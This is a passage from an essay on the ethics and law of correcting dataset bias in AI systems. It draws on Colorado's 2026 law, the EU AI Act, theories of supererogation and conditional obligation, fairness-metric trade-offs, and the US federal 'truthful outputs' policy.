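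Colorado has moved away from a duty to prevent bias. A 2024 state law required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April. On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, with duties that begin on 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

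The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers systems that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers must tell the organisations that use their systems about intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. The bill does not require them to check the data for bias or correct it. People who develop and use a system solely for research are exempt if the system plays no part in such decisions. The documentation duties do not cover medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees.

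Discrimination remains illegal under the state's other laws. If someone sues over a decision that a system influenced, the court must divide the fault between the developer and the user according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable only if the user used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. Neither may use a contract to shift its share of the liability to the other.

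The rules were still in draft in the autumn. The draft kept the January date, and the attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for a hearing on 26 October, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

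### From legal duty to moral duty

Article 10 of the EU AI Act shows that a duty to deal with bias that other people caused can at least be written down and assigned. European lawmakers evidently didn't think it too unfair to impose. But they may have chosen providers for convenience. Many countries require employers to deduct income tax from wages because a few employers are easier to supervise than millions of workers. That doesn't imply that employers had a moral duty to collect tax before the law required it.

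However, a law can create a new moral duty by settling who will do a job that several people could do. Drivers have no moral reason to keep left until everyone else does. Similarly, once Article 10 applies, a bank can reasonably expect the provider of a credit model to have examined the data, and may plan its own checks accordingly. A provider who secretly skips the examination then lets down people who rely on it, as well as breaking the law.

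As with the American rule on disparate impact, the lack of a legal duty is only weak evidence against a moral one. Late technical standards are a reason to postpone fines, but they don't justify releasing biased models in the meantime. Lawmakers may exempt research because they don't want officials supervising universities, and still expect researchers to be careful.

Colorado's law requires developers to disclose a model's "known limitations", so a developer who never tests a model on women may have nothing to disclose about how it performs for them. A court might still find that developer at fault if a woman sued for discrimination, and ignorance that the developer could easily have avoided is a poor moral excuse.

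## Requirement or voluntary good

According to the argument from non-causation, correcting dataset bias is at most a voluntary good for developers. This conclusion could be true even if the argument's premises are false, because the danger to patients, the developer's role and the injustice behind the data may all be reasons to correct a bias without together creating a duty.

### Acts beyond duty

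The philosopher J. O. Urmson began the modern debate about voluntary goods with "Saints and Heroes" (1958). Philosophers had usually sorted acts into those we must do, those we must not do and those that don't matter morally. Urmson described a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. The act matters a great deal, but the soldier would not have failed in any duty by holding back, and no officer could decently have ordered it. Urmson concluded that some good acts go beyond duty. Philosophers now call these acts supererogatory.

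The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) describes a common objection to treating the best available act as optional. The reasons for such an act outweigh the reasons against it, so not doing it seems wrong. The usual reply is that "ought" has more than one use. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, but "you ought to attend the faculty meeting" may state a requirement. Someone can likewise say that a balanced collection of skin photographs ought to exist without meaning that a particular developer must create it.

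People who accept that some good acts are supererogatory, meaning that they go beyond duty, disagree about what makes them so. John Rawls thought such acts would normally be duties if they did not involve loss or risk for the person who does them. On that view, correcting dataset bias can hardly be supererogatory if it takes only an afternoon. Others think even a small favour can be supererogatory, because part of its value lies in the giver's freedom not to do it.

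Better results for group B are an odd sort of favour, though. The children who got half portions at school could complain of discrimination, whereas people who receive no charity can't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

In 1988 Urmson regretted having brought the term "supererogation" into moral philosophy, because it lumped heroic sacrifices together with ordinary considerateness. "Correcting dataset bias" covers a similar range, from changing a cutoff in a morning to spending years photographing patients in clinics missing from the original collection. These tasks need not have the same moral status.

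### Three tests

To tell a duty from a voluntary good, it helps to ask whether leaving the act undone is wrong, whether other people may demand it, and whether someone who fails to do it deserves blame. In the case of the researcher who noticed the skewed skin photographs but never used them, all three answers seem to be yes for spending ten minutes on a message to the collection's managers, and no for spending three years taking new photographs.

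Correcting a bias is a duty if leaving it in place would be wrong. Whether the developer would deserve blame, and whether others would have the right to demand the correction, are evidence of this but don't settle it. A developer who has a good excuse for not knowing about a bias may do wrong without deserving blame, and a regulator may have no right to demand something that a developer still ought to do.

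People's own sense of duty is less reliable evidence. Heroes often say they only did what they had to, but would not expect the same of everyone else in their position. So a developer who feels bound to work through the summer on a dataset may still be doing more than duty requires. People can also mistake a duty for something optional. Fricker remarks that correcting a hidden prejudice can seem supererogatory.

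### Choosing when to help

Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties gives developers another way to accept a duty without owing any particular correction. Perfect duties, such as paying a debt, require a specific act. Imperfect duties, such as helping others, require people to adopt an aim but leave them some choice about whom to help, when and how much. A researcher who spends weekends teaching in a poor school could say that this is how they help, and that someone else can correct the photo dataset.

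That is a good answer to anyone who thinks every researcher must repair every skewed dataset, but it is a weak defense for someone who never helps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many Kant scholars have pointed out that imperfect duties are just as binding as perfect ones. A developer who drops fairness at every deadline has given up the aim rather than chosen when to pursue it.

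Kant also allows no latitude in perfect duties, such as the duty to be truthful. If a company has falsely told clinics that its classifier works on all skin tones, it can't make up for that by donating to a children's hospital.

Some philosophers think imperfect duties leave less freedom than this. Susan Hale argues that all supposedly supererogatory acts fall under imperfect duties, and that only a conflicting duty can excuse someone from doing them. Nobody has a duty to take a pleasant holiday, so Hale thinks people must give the money they would spend on one to those who are suffering. On this view, wanting to go home early would not excuse a developer from correcting dataset bias.

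### How much a duty to help can demand

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer proposed two principles of aid. Under the stronger one, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Under the weaker one, we ought to prevent it if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer's example was a child drowning in a shallow pond. Both principles require a passer-by to wade in, since muddy clothes are not morally significant.

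Both principles contradict premise 1, because neither depends on who caused the problem. Both would also require the ten-minute message. They differ over larger sacrifices. Giving up a year of evenings with one's children is morally significant, so the weaker principle would not require it. The stronger one might, if enough patients would otherwise get a wrong diagnosis.

The usual objection is that the stronger principle requires too much. There is always another child to save or dataset to repair, so people would have to keep giving until a further sacrifice would hurt them as much as it helped others, leaving them little time or money for their own lives. Defenders of the principle can reply that a missed tumour also seriously harms the patient, and that the objection is based only on what the helper loses. Even if the objection is right, it only limits how much people must sacrifice,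 and three weeks' work is much less likely to exceed that limit than three years'.

Singer's principles have another drawback as an argument for correcting datasets. If a team could prevent more suffering by giving three weeks' pay to a charity that fights malaria, the stronger principle would favour donating over correcting the dataset. That principle gives the team no special reason to attend to the patients its own model will be used on.

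### Free to do nothing, but not to do half

Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) discusses a case from Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) that may supply such a reason. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice. But it seems wrong to save only one child, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice.

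If that is right, saving both children is a conditional obligation, which binds you only if you choose to make a rescue that you were free not to make. Yet in *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer estimates that about half of the at least 300 people he asked found it plausible that anyone who may keep their money may give it to any charity they like. He argues that this is a mistake. We are free not to help because helping would require a sacrifice, and that reason doesn't apply to a choice between two ways of helping that require the same sacrifice. He therefore proposes that it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative if the alternative requires no greater sacrifice and everything else is equal.

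Developers might likewise assume that, because nobody forced them to build a screening tool, they are free to build whichever useful tool they like. Suppose a team has three options, and unaided clinicians err on 35 per cent of patients in both groups.

| Option | Errors in A (900 people) | Errors in B (100 people) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | 315 (35%) | 35 (35%) | 350 |
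| Release the tool as it is | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 |
| Work three more weeks, then release it | 45 (5%) | 10 (10%) | 55 |

Suppose also that the clinics can't install anything until next month, so the extra work delays nobody's care. Building the tool takes two years, which may be a good reason not to build it. But the team spends those two years whichever version it releases, so only the three extra weeks that the better version takes can justify releasing the worse one.

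Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, explain why only the difference in sacrifice between options matters. They distinguish requiring reasons, which tend to make an act obligatory, from justifying reasons, which only tend to make it permissible. If you would lose your legs by saving a stranger, the stranger's life is a requiring reason to save them, and the loss of your legs is a justifying reason not to. An act is permissible if the justifying reasons for it can outweigh the requiring reasons for each alternative. A sacrifice that both options involve gives no justification for choosing either over the other.

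They also describe a case in which you can save one person from a collapsing building without harm to yourself, but would lose your legs if you saved a second. You are required to save one person, and saving both is supererogatory. The developers' choice lies between this case and Horton's. The better result takes them extra work, so Pummer's principle about equal costs doesn't strictly apply, and we have to judge whether that work is burdensome enough to justify the worse result.

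### From three weeks to three years

Making the correction takes three weeks, which adds about 3 per cent to a two-year project. If the clinics screen 1,000 people a week in the proportions shown, it prevents 20 errors a week, or 1,040 a year. That seems a large benefit for so little work, so a team that releases the tool has a duty to make the correction.

The duty weakens as the correction takes more work. For a doctoral student, three more months might mean missing a job application, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that excuses them. Three more years would roughly double the length of a doctorate. The student's duty plausibly ends somewhere between a few months and a year of extra work, after which correcting the bias is good but not required.

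A company can bear a higher cost. If the team costs $10,000 a week, three weeks' work costs $30,000, or about $29 for each error it prevents in the first year. Three years' work costs $1.56 million, or $1,500 for each of those errors. A large manufacturer might still have a duty to do that work, but it might bankrupt a start-up. Pummer suggests that whether we may decline to do what is best depends on how much good it would do as well as how much we would have to give up. If the clinics screened only 1,000 people a year, the correction would prevent 20 errors a year, and a much smaller expense would be enough to end the duty.

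Pummer allows that someone who has already given up a lot to help others might be free to refuse another small sacrifice. That would excuse a volunteer who has maintained a free tool for ten years more readily than a company that was paid for its work.

When the duty to correct the tool lapses, less demanding duties remain. Pummer imagines that you could save one, two or three children for the same sacrifice. You ought to save all three or none, but if you aren't going to save all three, you ought to save two or none. Similarly, a student who can't spend three years on a correction should still spend an afternoon writing a warning about group B.

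So far nobody has had to wait for the tool. If clinics could use it today, each week of delay would cause 275 errors that the uncorrected tool would have prevented. The corrected tool would need about 41 weeks to make up for a three-week delay (825 errors) and about 41 years to make up for a three-year delay (42,900 errors).

These errors give the team a requiring reason to release the tool soon, because patients bear them. They don't excuse the team from the extra work, since the team could release the tool now with a warning and replace it with a corrected version in three weeks. If every error counts equally, this is better than either waiting or leaving the tool uncorrected. But this plan depends on the team finishing the correction after the clinics have paid.

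### Must everyone who helps do their best?

Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects that Horton's and Pummer's arguments start by assuming that we should do the most good unless we are permitted not to, usually because of the sacrifice it would require. Someone who rejects that assumption will not think a developer needs an excuse for releasing a tool that is good but could be better.

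This objection is stronger against a general duty to give to the best charity than against the duty to correct the screening tool. Theron Pummer bases requirements to help on preventing serious harm to individuals, not on promoting goodness in general, according to the University of St Andrews' *Theron Pummer's book—The Rules of Rescue—is officially out*. The people in group B who get a wrong result could ask why the team did not spare them when it would have taken so little effort. The team can't answer that it helped other people instead, because the corrected tool works just as well for group A.

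### Is it better to build nothing?

The argument from conditional obligation has an awkward consequence. It implies that it is permissible for the team to release nothing but wrong to release the uncorrected tool. It seems that someone choosing between a permissible act and a wrong one ought to choose the permissible one. So a team that refuses to do the extra work apparently ought to release nothing, even though the clinics will then make 350 errors in every 1,000 cases instead of 75, and even group B would be worse off.

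Horton's solution depends on what people are willing to do. If you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, losing them doesn't excuse you from saving both. So you ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought at least to save one. Likewise, a team willing to spend two years on a tool would have a duty to release the corrected version, and releasing the uncorrected one would be the next best option.

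Pummer finds two difficulties with this solution. It implies that nobody does anything supererogatory for others, because anyone who makes a sacrifice must have been willing to make it, and so had a duty to. It also seems to ask less of selfish people. Suppose two people keep their arms and let the children die. One was willing to help but couldn't bear to do it, and the other was never willing. Horton's view implies that only the willing person acted wrongly.

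Pummer instead denies that when one option is permissible and another is wrong, someone who won't do the best thing should always choose the permissible one. In some cases they should. For example, saying nothing is permissible and saying something nasty is wrong, so someone who won't say something nice should say nothing. But suppose one button would save 100 children, another would save the same 100 and also another child's foot, and pressing either would drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may refuse to press either, but pressing the first would be wrong because it would let the child lose a foot for no reason. It would be absurd to conclude that if you won't save the foot, you must let the 100 children die.

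Pummer answers that you ought to save both of Horton's children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one. Similarly, the team ought to release the corrected tool or nothing, but if it isn't going to make the correction, it may release the tool as it is. Critics can therefore blame the team for not spending the three weeks on the correction without telling it to withdraw the tool.

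In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz explains how a wrong act can be no worse than a permissible one. Whether an act is permissible depends on what the alternatives would require us to sacrifice, as well as on how good it is. Doing nothing can be permissible despite its bad results, because it spares us a sacrifice. But, as Muñoz writes, "A right not to sacrifice doesn't entail a right to waste your sacrifice!" Saving one child spares us nothing compared with saving two, so it can be wrong even though it is better than doing nothing.

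McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, suggests that saving one child is wrong but not impermissible, since it is better than doing nothing, which is permissible. Pummer finds it hard to see how an act could be wrong without being impermissible. Pummer's conditional permission preserves most of what McMahan wants and avoids this problem.

Other philosophers accept that saving nobody can be better than saving only one person, which is more plausible if the choice shows disrespect. Pummer describes someone who gives up both arms to save a child's left arm, when the same sacrifice would also have saved another child's life. This choice may insult the child who dies so badly that it is worse than doing nothing. A team that skips the three weeks because it despises group B is closer to this case than a team that skips them out of laziness. But raising group B's error rate from 30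 to 35 per cent would be an odd way to protect the group from an insult.

It may also be wrong for many companies to release nothing. Muñoz discusses a principle from Horton's later work, that it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm if you can do so without making anyone, including yourself, worse off and without breaking any moral constraint. If sales of the corrected tool would cover the company's costs, including what its developers could have earned on another project, the principle would require the company to release the corrected tool. Releasing the uncorrected tool would then be better than releasing nothing, but both would be wrong. Muñoz objects that people can't always recover what they give up. Most doctoral students can't, so they still need an answer like Pummer's.

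### If releasing the tool does harm

In all these arguments, the uncorrected tool counts as a smaller benefit. Pummer explicitly assumes that the helpful acts he compares cause no harm and infringe no rights. But suppose that, without the tool, clinicians would have cleared many of the people in group B whom it sends for needless biopsies. If releasing the tool counts as harming those people, the burden of correcting it is a much weaker excuse for not doing so.

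Muñoz notes that philosophers widely agree we have no special permission to enrich ourselves by violating rights such as the right against harm. A factory that poisons a river can't justify the poisoning by showing that a filter would take three years to install. It must install the filter or stop discharging the poison. Similarly, the team would have a duty to correct the tool or keep it away from group B. The duty to correct would still be conditional, because the team could release nothing, but it would no longer lapse if the correction took more work.

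The awkward consequence about building nothing also becomes easier to accept. If the uncorrected tool violates the rights of people in group B, a team that won't correct it has a good reason not to release it to them. If the clinics can tell the groups apart, they can still use the tool for group A and leave B to the clinicians. If they can't, A's patients would lose a great deal without the tool, and most people who believe in a right against harm think a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it. That benefit, rather than the team's wish to finish early, would have to justify the release.

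Consent could also change the verdict. The tool is slightly less likely than a clinician to be wrong about a patient in group B, so an informed patient might reasonably choose it. A surgeon who cuts into a consenting patient does not violate the patient's rights, even if the operation goes badly. But a patient in group B can't give informed consent to the tool unless the team has disclosed its error rate for that group and the clinic has told the patient.

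A team that is going to release a harmful tool anyway still ought to issue a warning and limit the tool's use. Philosophers illustrate this kind of duty with the example of a murderer, who must not kill at all but, if he is going to do it anyway, ought to do it gently.

A team that wrongly releases a harmful tool need not compensate by making an unrelated sacrifice. Muñoz and Pummer imagine two buttons, each of which would make Alice lose her legs. One would also save Betty's life, but you would lose your own legs. Pressing either is wrong, but they argue that someone who is going to press one need not choose the button that saves Betty. By the same reasoning, releasing the tool doesn't give the team a duty to fund a clinic in another city. Correcting the tool is different, because it would protect the people whom the team is about to harm.

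## When correcting the data helps and when it harms

In the example, three extra weeks of work cut group B's error rate from 30 to 10 per cent by stipulation. Real corrections are less reliable, and some achieve nothing or hurt the people they are meant to help. Nobody can have a duty to do what is impossible, or what would plainly do more harm than good, so what developers owe depends partly on what the available methods can achieve.

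### What each method needs

Developers can change the training data, the training procedure, or how the model's scores become decisions, as Baumann (2025) explains in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. They can also measure and disclose a bias, restrict the model's use, or withhold the model.

| Method | What it needs | Who bears the main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and disclose | Group labels, correct outcomes, enough cases | The developer | The labels share the model's mistakes, or nobody reads the results |
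| Reweight | Group labels and varied examples from each group | Sometimes the larger group | The data lack the necessary information |
| Collect more data | Access, consent, time and money | The developer or a funder, and the people recorded | The new records repeat the old errors |
| Adjust outputs | Informative scores and often each person's group | Whoever gets the extra errors | Ill and healthy people get the same scores |
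| Restrict use | Knowledge of where the model is weak | The excluded group | Users ignore the restriction |
| Withhold release | Control over the release | Everyone the model would have helped | Existing care is worse |

Measuring a bias takes more cases than researchers may expect. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 6 of 20 dark-skinned patients. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its true error rate could be from roughly 15 to 50 per cent. If it misclassifies 120 of 400, the range narrows to roughly 26 to 35 per cent.

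The developer also needs correct answers to compare the model with. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies models that outline objects in pictures, such as a lesion on skin. The researchers looked for biased labels by checking where the model and the human annotators disagreed. But disagreement can also mean the model is wrong or some pictures are harder to outline. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes will agree with them, so the check understates the worst bias, as it did in a simulation with the bias set to 100 per cent. Experts can verify some of the outlines, but most such collections, including the ISIC collection of skin images, have no verified ones.

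Reweighting is much cheaper than collecting data. If a dataset has photographs of 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, counting each patient in B nine times gives the groups equal influence on training. But reweighting adds no new patients. If only two of the 100 have a rare tumour, the model may learn the peculiarities of those two. Only photographs of more patients from group B would help, and at $100 each, 800 more would cost $80,000.

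Even if the data are accurate, reweighting them involves a moral choice. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon built a tool to rate résumés for technical jobs from one to five, and trained it on ten years of its own hiring data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that better data quality would not have corrected the tool's bias against women, because the hiring data were accurate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 past recruits were men. Counting each woman four times would train the tool as if the company had hired equal numbers of men and women. The developers could instead match women's share of applicants or of engineering graduates, but they could not determine from hiring records which target was right.

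Balanced numbers don't guarantee equal treatment either. *Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) describes a study by Degelin and colleagues of systems that recommend research grants using BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The systems remained biased against Black lead researchers even with balanced data and no explicit identity markers, and including researchers' names in the fine-tuning made the bias worse. After balancing, Asian and Hispanic researchers received disproportionately lower-valued recommendations. A team that balanced its data and stopped checking would have missed these problems. BERT is tiny by current standards, so the study is weak evidence of how today's chatbots would respond.

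Developers can adjust a model's outputs without seeing inside it, so this method suits those who build on another company's work. However, the results depend on how well the scores separate ill patients from healthy ones. If the classifier gives ill and healthy patients in group B the same scores, a new cutoff can only reduce missed illnesses by adding needless tests, or the reverse.

A model can also become biased again after its data is corrected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a proof by Ensign and colleagues that a predictive policing model can become biased from an unbiased start, because police retrain it on arrests that its own predictions led to. For example, two districts might have equal crime even though police have by chance made 11 arrests in one and 10 in the other. If police patrol only the district with more recorded arrests and make one arrest a day,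 the count after ten days is 21 to 10. Correcting the original data would not stop such a gap from growing again.

When the data cannot be corrected, a developer who has not yet released a model can still restrict its use, withhold it, or disclose what nobody has tested.

### When a correction assumes the wrong cause

One part of Baumann's thesis, based on a 2023 paper, uses artificial datasets with known biases to study how each kind of bias affects a model. Baumann reports that a correction can mislead when it assumes the wrong source of bias. With real data, the developer may not know the source.

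Suppose hospital records list 100 cases of a disease per 1,000 people in group A, and 50 per 1,000 in group B. Doctors may have missed half of B's cases, or the disease may be rarer in B. A developer who assumes that doctors missed them might adjust the model to flag 100 people per 1,000 in each group. If the assumption is right, the change could find 50 patients per 1,000 in B whom doctors overlooked. If the disease is rarer in B, at least 50 of every 100 people flagged there don't have it and will be sent for needless tests.

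More analysis of the same records may not show whether the labels are unfair. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) examines models that score applications after converting the text to lists of numbers. If changing an applicant's gender in the text changes the score, prejudice among past assessors may have made the labels unfair. But the score can also change when the labels are fair, if the numbers leave out something relevant. Suppose women do more public service and it predicts success, but the numbers don't capture it. The model may then use signs of gender as a substitute. According to the paper, the two problems are often indistinguishable in practice, yet they need different remedies. Unfair labels need to be replaced, but if relevant information is missing, the model needs a fuller description of each applicant.

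Bias can also come from the model's formula. The relationship between HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and the complications of diabetes differs across ancestries, so a single formula for everyone could be wrong for some groups even if the dataset represented them all equally. The developer would need to let the formula vary between groups before adding more patients would help.

In the hospital example, doctors could find the cause by re-examining 200 of the 950 people in B whom the records list as healthy. They would expect to find about ten cases if earlier doctors had missed half the cases in B, and hardly any if the records were right. A duty to correct dataset bias therefore often requires developers to investigate first, and those who can't have good reason to warn users about the possible bias rather than confidently adjust the data.

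### Fairness measures that conflict

Even a developer who knows the cause of a bias has to decide what counts as a successful correction. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. As Demirchyan recounts, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be wrongly rated high risk. White defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black defendants who did to be wrongly rated low risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high rating was equally likely to be correct for both races.

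Both could be right, for the same arithmetical reason as in Demirchyan's example, where half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. The tool there is equally reliable for both groups on two measures, but its false positive rate (the share of people who won't reoffend but get a high rating) is 20 per cent in A and 5 per cent in B. Without perfect predictions, closing that gap means giving up equality on another measure. Suppose the developer can move either group's cutoff, with 1,000 people in each group:

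| | Wrongly rated high, of those who won't reoffend | High ratings that are right | Reoffenders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original cutoff | 100 of 500 (20%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| B, original cutoff | 40 of 800 (5%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| A, higher cutoff | 25 of 500 (5%) | 225 of 250 (90%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |
| B, lower cutoff | 160 of 800 (20%) | 180 of 340 (53%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

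Raising A's cutoff spares 75 people a wrong rating, but the tool then misses 175 more reoffenders, some of whose victims may also belong to group A. Lowering B's cutoff equalises the false positive rates by wrongly rating 120 more people in B, and spares nobody in A. Philosophers call this levelling down. Baumann's thesis identifies real trade-offs of this sort, in which constraints meant to increase fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off.

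Statistical parity, which requires a model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group, can be just as dangerous. Demirchyan imagines an algorithm that detects a life-threatening condition and flags more people in one group because more of them have it. Forcing the rates to match would probably make the predictions less accurate and endanger the more vulnerable group.

Nobody can have a duty to satisfy all these measures at once, but developers can sometimes avoid the conflict by improving the model. Better photographs of dark skin, for example, could reduce both missed tumours and needless biopsies. Where a trade-off remains, the developer has to choose a measure that suits the model's use and should also publish the results on the others. Otherwise, as Demirchyan warns, developers can pick whichever definition makes their algorithm look fair.

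### Losing useful information

Some critics object to correction even when it works. Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, argue that removing bias from a language model can also remove useful information, while leaving it in place risks perpetuating or amplifying it. Many language models represent words as points in a mathematical space, with words that people use in similar ways close together. In some of them, "woman" is near "homemaker" but not near "computer programmer". These associations are a bad basis for ranking job applicants, even though they accurately reflect how people have written about women.

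Deery and Bailey distinguish descriptive accuracy from normative correctness, which means getting things morally right. They imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs anything morally objectionable. If someone robs a shop, the iBlur hides the robber's face, which the police need to see. A recording that left out a boss's sexist remarks would be useless as evidence against the boss.

They therefore prefer to control what a biased system does rather than remove its bias. Similarly, some orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen, which keeps the panel from acting on its prejudices even if they remain. Deery and Bailey also think it impractical to remove every bias from the enormous collections of text that developers use to train language models.

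Their argument has less force against correcting demographic skew. They set bias from bad sampling aside as "a different matter", and adding dark-skinned patients to a collection that left them out makes it more descriptively accurate. They also discuss how Kodak adjusted its film to suit light skin, so it depicted darker skin badly. Correcting the film would have made the pictures fairer and more accurate. Some critics argue that language models' training text leaves out marginalised people's voices. If so, the models also don't accurately describe how people in general use language.

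The dilemma is more serious when the data accurately record an unfair world. Even then, developers can often keep two versions. A historian studying sexism could use the original word associations while a recruiter used a corrected model. Arriagada-Bruneau quotes Jamie Brandon as saying that debiasing a model "censors out insights" that could lead an organisation to change. Here too, a company can keep the uncorrected results as evidence of its past hiring without using them to choose its next employee.

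Controlling a biased model's outputs is harder after the developer releases it, because the developer has little say in what others build with it. Someone who downloads the model, for example, may never use a filter that runs on the developer's own website. The case for correcting the model itself is therefore stronger when the developer plans to let others adapt it.

### Correction and "truthful outputs"

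The US government has turned a version of the accuracy objection into policy. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), warns that ideological biases or social agendas built into models "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output". It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as one concern and gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings.

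Despite its broader language, the order covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate private ones. Suppliers' models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, but a supplier can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the judgements built into its model. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. This guidance took effect on 11 March 2026 and is due to lapse on 11 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

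In a second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the president went further, writing that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". He told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a draft on 1 July 2026 and says it took comments until 31 July. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, Reuters, 2026) reports that the agency said companies might break the law by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. By then, Colorado had repealed its original AI law, as *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes, and the replacement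 doesn't require developers to correct bias.

The draft drew several kinds of objection. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, denied that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, replied that the government may not install itself as "the arbiter of truth". The law firm ZwillGen argued in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that the commission misunderstood what accuracy means for an AI system.

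The federal position is right about some cases. A picture of a medieval pope as a woman is false if the user asked for history. But a request for a picture of "a doctor" has no single correct answer, so showing both women and men is not false. Better data on dark skin would make a skin-cancer classifier more accurate. The makers of the care-management algorithm also did not make it less accurate about patients' health when they stopped relying on costs alone to measure it.

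If a model estimates that a loan applicant has an 85 per cent chance of repaying, a developer who makes it report 95 per cent has falsified the estimate. The bank could instead accept an 85 per cent chance because discrimination lowered the applicant's income. That decision might be unfair or unwise, but it can't be false. Developers can therefore avoid much of the accuracy objection by leaving the estimate alone and helping the bank change its rule for approving loans.

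Cofone and Khern-am-nuai challenge the idea that fairness reduces accuracy, even in predictions of crime. When developers measure accuracy against biased arrest records, a model that copies the bias looks more accurate than one that corrects it. COMPAS is right only about 65 per cent of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice. They also cite research showing that developers can almost always find several equally accurate models for the same task, so they may be able to choose a less biased one. But since nobody has reliable figures on who commits crimes, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai can't directly measure how a correction affects predictions of crime itself. Their argument undermines the usual evidence that fairness reduces accuracy, but it doesn't prove that fairness never does.

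Even the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) leaves developers a way to correct bias. It allows that a company may be able to avoid deceiving consumers by telling them truthfully what its model aims to do. A developer who corrects a bias has good reason to disclose the correction anyway, since doctors and lenders need to know what the scores mean.

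### More data can mean more surveillance

Collecting more data about a group can also expose its members to harm. Suppose a company improves a face-recognition system by gathering thousands of photographs of Black people. The system will then misidentify fewer Black people, which could prevent wrongful arrests. But it will also help the police track those who have done nothing wrong. Black people may be worse off with the more accurate system if the police already watch their neighbourhoods more closely than others. Deery and Bailey agree with the sociologist Ruha Benjamin that we often have to ask whose faces a camera records most before we ask whether its pictures are accurate.

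The labels needed to correct data can also cause harm. Arriagada-Bruneau reports Sara Hooker's point that developers can correct data only if they know in advance which sensitive characteristics lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. A list of patients by ethnicity or sexuality would help a developer test a model, but anyone who stole it could use it to target those patients.

A promise to use the data only for medicine may not protect people once copies exist, as the makers of the Duke campus videos discovered. A hospital can reduce the risk by keeping the photographs and labels on its own computers and letting developers send their models there for testing. Such a test might need only a few hundred patients, all of whom could agree to take part. Training needs many more patients, but it could also be done on the hospital's computers.

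The model's purpose also matters. Dark-skinned patients who agree to share photographs with a skin clinic may get better diagnoses. People whose faces end up in a police system may only get more attention from the police. If a group would be safer without the system, the developer's duty is to restrict or withhold it, and improving its accuracy for that group could be wrong.

### Caution instead of correction

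Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, put more of the burden on the people who act on a model's results. They use the term "doxastic negligence" (negligence in forming beliefs) for basing a belief about how to treat someone solely on an algorithm's output, without considering whether that output should decide the matter. A loan officer can be negligent in this way even if the model is accurate and the officer's belief is correct.

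Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach start from the idea that justice requires treating like cases alike. A single mother applying for credit may have gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Another applicant may pose the same credit risk without having faced that disadvantage. A model based only on credit risk treats the two applicants alike, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the injustice can make their cases different.

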